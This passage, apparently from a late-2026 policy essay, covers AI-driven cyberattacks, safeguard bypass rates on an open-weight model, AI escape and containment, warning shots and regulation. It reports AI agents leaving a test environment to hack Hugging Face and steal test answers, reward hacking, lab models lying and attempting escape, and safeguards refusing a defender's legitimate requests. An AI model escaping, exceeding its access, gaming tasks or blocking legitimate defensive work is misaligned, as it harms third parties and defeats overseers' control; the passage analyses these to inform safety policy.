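That is longer than the software industry's usual 90-day disclosure window, after which the finder of a flaw may publish it whether or not a fix exists. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will cut its own window to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay secret for three months. If somebody else has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in any given month, the flaw has a 94% chance of staying private for 90 days. At 30% a month, that chance falls to 34%. VulnCheck's figures support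 this, since the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between early September and early November.

Disclosing software flaws sooner puts pressure on maintainers to fix them quickly and lets users protect themselves earlier, but attackers also learn about flaws that haven't been fixed. Anthropic will agree to longer disclosure schedules for software that is hard to update, including some that runs critical infrastructure, so the organisations that most need protection will often be the last to get it.

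### The end of the head start

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 around the end of August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found it comparable to Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this verdict, but the US government's testing centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

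The buffer for this capability therefore lasted a little under five months, well short of the eight that past trends had suggested.

The wave of attacks that many people feared did not follow at once. The researcher Nathan Lambert, whose view Blanco relays, found on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws, out of its 442, that attackers had exploited, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws before attackers found them, so, as with Y2K, one can't tell from it whether the alarm was false or the defence succeeded.

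Later reports were worse. In a speech in early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used one such program against the European Commission.

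The timing of the attacks fits the end of the buffer, but the details fit less well. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses attacked were new, and the tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal couldn't already get. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Project Glasswing looked for unknown flaws, but many victims had left known ones unfixed, and restricting Mythos could not help them.

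The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, which suggests that the agency thinks the gravest danger is still ahead. In September one of its senior officials, Dave Chismon, explained why he expects AI to help attackers more. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes him citing a maxim that problems of attack are technical. Defenders' problems tend to be about permission and priorities. An attacker can run an AI agent on a network without caring whether something breaks, but a hospital that did the same on its own systems could harm patients.

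### A harder test

In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network in a simulation. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, the hardened network that two OpenAI models later compromised in every completed run. Unlike the earlier exercise, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find, and security specialists had reviewed its design, so the models had to find a way through that its builders didn't know about.

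Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, had failed every time. Someone with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts at $168 each.

Several of the test conditions described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) made the task easier than a real attack. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once someone noticed. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. Their usual safeguards were also off. The network was smaller than most companies' and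 had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but less to search, so it is harder to judge whether these conditions made the task easier.

The test is strong evidence that careful design will not protect an unmonitored network, at least once an attacker is inside. It provides little evidence about networks with alert defenders, which large banks have but small hospitals usually lack.

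OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with tighter safeguards, and reserves the more permissive version for vetted security users. The release started a new buffer, the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up, before they had made full use of the last one. If open-weight models follow five to eight months behind, as the figures for 2026 suggest, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's capability between about April and July 2027. Many maintainers will probably still be working through the flaws that Mythos found.

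### Who was left unprotected

Ee and Kraprayoon support Project Glasswing and proposed something like it a year before it began, but they argued in June that a head start does little good without a plan to use it. They compare such a head start to the time China gained from its "zero Covid" policy. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were less effective than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

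Their main concern is what they call trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals, water companies and port authorities. These often hold sensitive data or run essential services on old equipment, and they can't pay security staff as much as banks do. They were reasonably safe while skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets, but cheap AI removes that protection. A new model is of little use to a hospital that has nobody to supervise it. Installing updates quickly is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

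The US government's health research agency is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Researchers can test these tools on replicas of hospital networks. Ee and Kraprayoon want similar programmes for water, ports and power, along with engineers to install the tools. In October Anthropic widened access to its security models, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the bottleneck.

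Five months was thus enough for large software companies to fix many flaws in their own products, but too short for volunteer maintainers, who would have benefited from a longer buffer. It made almost no difference to many hospitals and utilities because hardly anyone was using the time to help them. The hospitals mainly needed money and staff rather than more time.

Cybersecurity is also one of the easier cases. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas protection against engineered diseases requires stockpiles of masks, better disease monitoring and factories that can make vaccines quickly. Toner thought the buffer had already begun in early 2025 for AI that could help novices create known biological threats. She listed possible measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but stressed that she was not a biosecurity expert.

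The International AI Safety Report for 2026 expects safeguards on AI systems to fail sometimes, so it recommends resilience measures such as stronger infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. It finds that most of these efforts are at an early stage, with little evidence on how well they work. Governments also have no agreed way to measure their own preparedness. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Milan Gandhi and colleagues proposed in 2025, would provide one. It groups indicators under a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with harm as it happens and its capacity to adapt afterwards. Two countries that use the same AI model could therefore get very different risk assessments. But the framework will only be useful once someone has collected the data and checked that countries that score well suffer less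 harm.

### Whether the same approach works for loss of control

Bernardi and colleagues apply their five steps to a gradual loss of control as well as to misuse, and they note that the "use" need not involve a human user. The three forms of adaptation also apply to loss of control. Banks and cloud companies could refuse to deal with AI systems that no identifiable person is responsible for (avoidance), security teams could detect and block a system that tried to break into their networks (defence), and power companies could keep the ability to run their plants by hand (remedy).

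Ordinary security would help too. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. Martin's September article reports that most got in by basic means, including passwords and keys that people had left exposed. An organisation that closed those gaps to keep out criminals would also have kept out these models.

The adaptation buffer is much less useful against misaligned AI than against misuse. A capability that criminals could misuse becomes dangerous to the public mainly when criminals get it, usually some time after a responsible company first had it, but a misaligned system that could escape human control would be dangerous as soon as it existed. The buffer could even be negative. Companies use new models internally before announcing them, so outsiders might learn of the capability only after it had done harm. Toner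 says explicitly that her argument does not cover this risk. Delaying release would not help much, so forecasting is the only one of her two methods that could still give people time.

When people misuse AI, defenders also have better tools than most attackers. Companies could use Mythos to search their software for flaws months before criminals had GLM-5.3. If the most capable AI system were the adversary, the people opposing it would have to rely on weaker systems or on copies of it that they couldn't trust. This is the weak point in Buterin's proposals for defence. Criminals already adapt to new defences, but nobody has had to defend against an adversary that understood the defences better than the people who built them.

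The extra starting access in the Zero Energy test makes it weaker evidence about attacks from outside, but more relevant to a misaligned model, which would begin inside its developer's network. Developers cannot safely assume that strong perimeter security and careful design would contain such a model. They would need people or trustworthy systems to monitor what it did, and the test had no such monitoring.

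### Responding once control is slipping

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, recommended in 2025 that governments and developers prepare for such incidents as they do for other emergencies. Someone has to detect the problem, tell people with the authority to act, and contain the system. These steps go faster if everyone has agreed beforehand what counts as an incident, whom to call and who may switch off a profitable service.

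AISI's incident in July is a small but encouraging precedent, since staff contained the agents about an hour after discovering what they were doing. The time it takes to discover an escape matters at least as much as the time it takes to contain it. If the copies of an escaped system doubled in number every six hours, there would be one copy to find after an hour and 4,096 after three days. A search that removed 99% of those would leave about 41, which could grow back to 4,096 in about 40 hours. However, the most capable models need many expensive chips, so they could run in far fewer places than an ordinary computer virus, and cloud companies could look for them.

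The strongest doubts concern an AI system that has already spread. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined three last resorts against such a system: nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics, a worldwide shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs to hunt it down. He found none of them dependable. An internet shutdown would need almost every country to cooperate, and would cut off hospitals and food distributors along with the AI. The hunting programs might themselves become dangerous.

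Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to stay hidden until no response could succeed. If they are right, emergency plans would be useless against such a system. The plans would still be useful against the systems of 2026, which have made mistakes that people could see, and against somewhat stronger ones that misjudged their chances of success. How much the plans reduce the risk of catastrophe would then depend on whether a weaker system fails first and whether people use the time afterwards to fix the problems it exposed.

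## Whether warnings lead to action

A visible failure helps only if people respond to it, and Yudkowsky has long doubted that they will. In 2017 he argued that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. He illustrated this with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who deliberately ignored it.

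Most of those students looked around, saw two calm faces and decided the smoke must be harmless. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can walk out without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thought people would never get such a moment with AI. Leading scientists had said what would convince them that human-level AI was close, and by his account they were waiting until they could see how to build it with the tools they had, their own work felt easy, and a system impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. These signs would come very late, if at all, because research rarely feels easy to the people doing it and a system doesn't seem magical to someone who knows how to build it.

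He was making two predictions: that no event would settle the matter for everybody, and that people would not act together without one.

### Barnett's objection

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett criticized what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He thought it had made some sense when Yudkowsky pictured a small team building AI in a basement, because nobody can regulate a project they don't know about, but much less sense once large companies were selling AI to the public.

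One of his examples was a scenario that the researcher Marius Hobbhahn published in 2022. In it, a criminal uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and another AI system tries to escape from its data centre, but the public forgets such incidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had found this implausible. People understand oil spills, so one spill doesn't make them fear a wave of others. He expected a much stronger reaction to harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

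Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point. By the end of 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had hosted an international summit, and Congress had held hearings, although AI had so far done little harm. He gave three reasons for expecting the attention to last:

- People think ahead, and they often listen to well-informed experts.
- AI will improve noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to study its failures and demonstrate them.
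- People naturally care about not being killed by AI.

Barnett also estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or use a second model as a lie detector. Developers could also make many slightly different copies of a model and hope that an honest one would expose the others. He didn't claim that any of these methods was foolproof, but he expected regulators to tighten the rules as evidence about deception accumulated.

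He worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who infringed no copyright. Critics think the law discouraged research that would have made computers more secure.

### What makes a warning shot work

In August 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to work on superintelligence published a checklist for predicting whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. It has eight criteria:

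1. Likely: an event of this kind will plausibly happen.
2. Timely: it happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
4. Sudden: people experience a single shocking moment and don't get used to the danger gradually.
5. Unexpected: it surprises the people who need to change their minds.
6. Attributed: they recognise that AI caused it.
7. Backlash: it turns them against further AI development and doesn't make them want more AI.
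8. Response available: somebody has a workable policy ready.

Even a terrible event can fail to prompt action. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, investigators might never prove it, just as they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and many people would want better AI to help develop vaccines. Generals who saw AI win a battle would probably buy more of it. Robots that use force could become normal one step at a time. Drones have already dropped tear gas on crowds and helped capture military positions without infantry, and no step has caused a lasting reaction.

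Technical sophistication doesn't make an event visceral either. Few people outside the security world remember that hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's controls. But the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

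The checklist leads to pessimism about any particular event because the event must meet all eight criteria. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all eight is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Among ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all eight is about 84%. That is more encouraging, but it holds only if people who have ignored nine alarming events take the tenth as seriously as if it were the first.

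On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that warnings won't lead to action. By August 2025, AI systems had lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the public had mostly shown little concern. They expect slightly more competent attempts to get no more attention. They also fear that people would learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping him, the developer might argue that it needed to build a smarter model that would recognize the trick.

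They do think a shock can lead to drastic action if powerful people have already decided what they want. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government were able to do so, although that government was largely unrelated to the attacks. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way if they had prepared for it.

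Other people who fear AI think governments could act without a disaster. They argue that politicians often wait for one because most dangers don't threaten the politicians themselves. In their view, a misaligned superintelligence would kill politicians along with everybody else, so politicians who understood this would treat it like the threat of war with a rival power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they couldn't agree on the details.

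The nuclear example supports both sides, because the governments that first understood the bomb also raced to build it. OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports his warning that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. A leader who understands the danger will want nobody to build a superintelligence, but if she thinks a rival will build one anyway, she may decide to build one first.

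### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two AI models when agents running on them hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment or to steal the test answers from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and reported it to the police. It did so days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI described the event as an "unprecedented cyber incident". A month later, it called the incident a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

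Within days, other AI executives demanded more information. OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). METR separately investigated and found that the attack was much bigger than previously believed. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

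OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team inside the company had seen agents go online without permission about two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

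OpenAI also identified a possible cause. Training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a goal by unintended means, which may have encouraged them to do it again. OpenAI understands the problem better than Yudkowsky and Soares's alchemists understood mercury, but much less well than NASA's engineers understood the Apollo 1 fire, because it can't trace each of the agents' decisions to a specific fault.

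### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed this work gradually as it improved security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety rules, in Astra, another model it was preparing to release. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

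OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused great cost and delay.

Outsiders had trouble judging how much the slowdown meant. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that the company did not answer questions about when it began. In China, Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports suspicions that the pause was marketing, or that companies could use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. It also notes that OpenAI was under a lot of pressure. The company's revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter, but its operating loss grew from $9.3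 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would mainly affect later ones. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) shows that, as he predicted, GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after OpenAI's announcement about the model's hacking abilities. The pause was therefore real but short, and it's unclear how many of the problems OpenAI had solved by the time it ended.

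### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version has 1,171 signatures, and Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day after publication. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Boaz Barak signed too, although he and Edelman had argued that AI won't take over the world.

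The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of them, told Nolan that they want only the ability to pause later.

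The incident probably helped attract signatures, but it can't be the whole explanation. Axios reports that Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. It also reports that Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit to two advocacy groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

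John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the signatories, wrote that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. His reason bears directly on Yudkowsky's thesis, because common knowledge is what a fire alarm provides. An employee who had kept quiet because her colleagues seemed calm could now see that more than a thousand of them were worried. But people are supposed to leave at once when a fire alarm sounds, whereas the signatories were asking someone to create the means to respond.

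### How the incident scores

The table applies the August checklist to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | Yes | It happened. |
| Timely | Probably | Staff could still switch off the models involved. |
| Visceral | Barely | Nobody suffered injury or lost an essential service. |
| Sudden | Yes | The whole story broke within a week. |
| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised many officials, but safety researchers had predicted something like it. |
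| Attributed | Yes | OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible. |
| Backlash | Partly | Some people wanted slower development, while others wanted better security or more open AI. |
| Response available | Partly | Proposals existed for testing and reporting, but not for an international slowdown. |

The attack's greatest weakness as a warning is that most people had no reason to feel it, since it caused nothing like queues for petrol. Altman said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", but he runs the company responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained soon afterwards that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

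The attack did surprise some people whose views matter. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly of AISI, who said that many had dismissed misalignment as science fiction until recently. It also quotes Hobbhahn, who now runs the testing company Apollo Research and called the attack a wake-up call. Four years earlier, he had imagined the public forgetting such incidents within days.

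Later incidents may have less effect, because people can get used to a run of similar reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins within weeks, though these were less striking because their models already had access to the internet. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test.

Attribution is also less simple than the table suggests. Everyone agreed that AI carried out the attack, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. A security researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini suspected that OpenAI had simply failed to secure its laboratory. OpenAI at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem too. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated until September, that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve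 hard tasks. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different remedies, because better security would not correct the models' misalignment.

People disagreed even more about what to do next. Congressman Greg Casar called for compulsory independent testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. A specialist in online identity wanted better credentials. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted fewer restrictions. While his company was defending itself, safeguards on the leading American models had blocked its requests for help, because requests to analyse an attack look much like requests to prepare one, and it had to use a Chinese open-weight model instead. Barnett worried about clumsy safety measures like this.

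Most of these people wanted the same things before the attack. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's point about Iraq, and it makes the last criterion especially important. Where somebody had a modest proposal ready, it made progress. Soon after the disclosure, METR suggested that companies log such incidents and thoroughly investigate the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). About a month later, METR published its investigation of this one. Nobody had a comparable plan for slowing AI development in several countries at once, as *Pacing the Frontier* admits.

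The incident partly worked as a warning. The public took it seriously, contrary to what Yudkowsky and Soares had expected, and OpenAI changed how it works. But the attack did not produce a consensus that anyone should stop.

### Attention and promises

The November 2026 mid-term elections are a broader measure of public interest. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and AI was a prominent issue for the first time. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). But candidates talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well, while those backed by the AI industry did poorly.

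People are paying attention to the risks of AI, though much of that attention goes to problems other than loss of control. Barnett was right that people would pay attention, and they did so sooner than most pessimists expected.

In September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Also in September, Siddiqui reports, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals. No joint pause had followed by early December.

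Governments have also made promises. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) explains that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, which are among the most important developers.

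Promises can still matter if they lead people to expect cooperation. But a company can abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and in most cases nobody can sue it for doing so.

### Binding rules

Even an official measure can be reversed quickly. President Biden's order of October 2023, which Barnett cited as a clear sign of serious attention, required the leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His advisers wanted to speed up American AI development, and some thought that large companies were exaggerating the dangers to win rules that would burden smaller rivals.

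Trump's policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. According to Kahn and Forlini, an order in early June required federal agencies to strengthen their networks and set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking abilities. Developers could volunteer to let the government test models for 30 days before release. The order ruled out any compulsory licence.

In practice the government went further. In the same week it imposed export controls on Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls about two weeks later. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July after talks about its safeguards.

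These decisions came before the attack on Hugging Face, and Mythos had caused no disaster, so they support the view that leaders can act on a demonstration alone. They also leave a gap, because controls on release could not have stopped the main model in the attack, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallich thinks most existing regulation has the same gap, because it doesn't cover what companies do with models internally.

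State legislatures have written more durable rules. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $6.7 billion, or about $1 million every 20 minutes.

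Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the audits don't begin until 2028. Audits could be more useful than published frameworks, because an auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised.

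Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company released an advanced model.
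- The SAFE AI Act, so far only a draft for discussion, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban would also cover existing systems.

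According to Transformer, the elections have made strong legislation much more likely, but any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027, most of its measures would take effect in December 2028.

### Whether the danger has fallen

A law or a pause can do little to reduce the risk even when the people behind it are sincere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and it plans to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

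In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project gives a median estimate that six weeks of training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about one-seventeenth of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped.

The estimate may undervalue the decision because Anthropic wanted the six weeks for safety work, and a useful improvement in security would reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the original date. The company has also shown that a developer can delay a major training run without being forced to by a disaster or a court order. OpenAI and Anthropic have now each slowed down alone for a few weeks, despite what Axios reports as a consensus that no laboratory can risk doing so. Neither has tested what would happen if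 it stopped for a year.

OpenAI's new monitoring is the most concrete improvement to come from the July attack. Previously, the company did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. Now it requires this for all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work. This rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when the staff on duty let a suspicious test continue, by making staff justify continuing rather than stopping. Monitoring is also expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

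Such changes should make a repeat of the July attack less likely. It is unclear how much less likely, because outsiders have not published a test of the new system and staff under pressure may again be tempted to let a valuable experiment run. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is another good sign, but we can't use it to measure how much OpenAI's training has improved, because there is no comparable score for the model that led the attack. Neither the changes nor the low cheating rate is strong evidence about a system that can hide its intentions from its monitors.

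The evidence weakens at each step from concern to safety. Attention to AI is widespread, and companies have made many promises. There are a few binding rules, mostly about disclosure. Measured reductions in risk are rare, and the only published estimate for a pause is a matter of days.

### Barnett's forecast at the end of 2026

Barnett's deadline is still eight years away, so it's too early to judge his forecast. None of the three state laws specifies tests for deception, although a developer could include some in the framework it publishes. The federal proposals come closer to requiring them, because a regulator that evaluates models before release could demand such tests.

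The evidence for his first reason is mixed. American officials thought ahead when they restricted Mythos, but OpenAI saw its agents misbehave for weeks and carried on. His second reason has held up well, since the models of 2026 gave researchers plenty of failures to study, though AI is now improving faster than he had reason to expect in 2023. The elections and the *Pacing the Frontier* statement support his third reason. The revocation of Biden's order counts against it, but by the end of 2026 the trend supported it again. His range of 60–90% still looks reasonable.

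Even if Barnett is right about what American regulators will do by 2035, their rules could come too late for the systems that most need testing. If the probability of such rules is 75%, the middle of his range, and is spread evenly over the remaining eight years, the chance that they exist by the end of 2028 is only about 19%. Recent momentum probably raises that chance, but Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion will probably happen by then. The rules would also need to work on models that can recognise a test, and Barnett's forecast requires only that they be sensible.

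## How the disagreement can be assessed

Anyone can check Barnett's forecast in 2035, but much of the dispute is about events that are further off or may never happen. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has been trying to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk and what would change their minds.

### The tournament of 2022

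The Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

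When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters further off. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so early, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

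This doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected. The results give good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for AI progress, but much weaker reason to distrust their view of what AI will do once it is powerful.

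### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would bring their views closer together.

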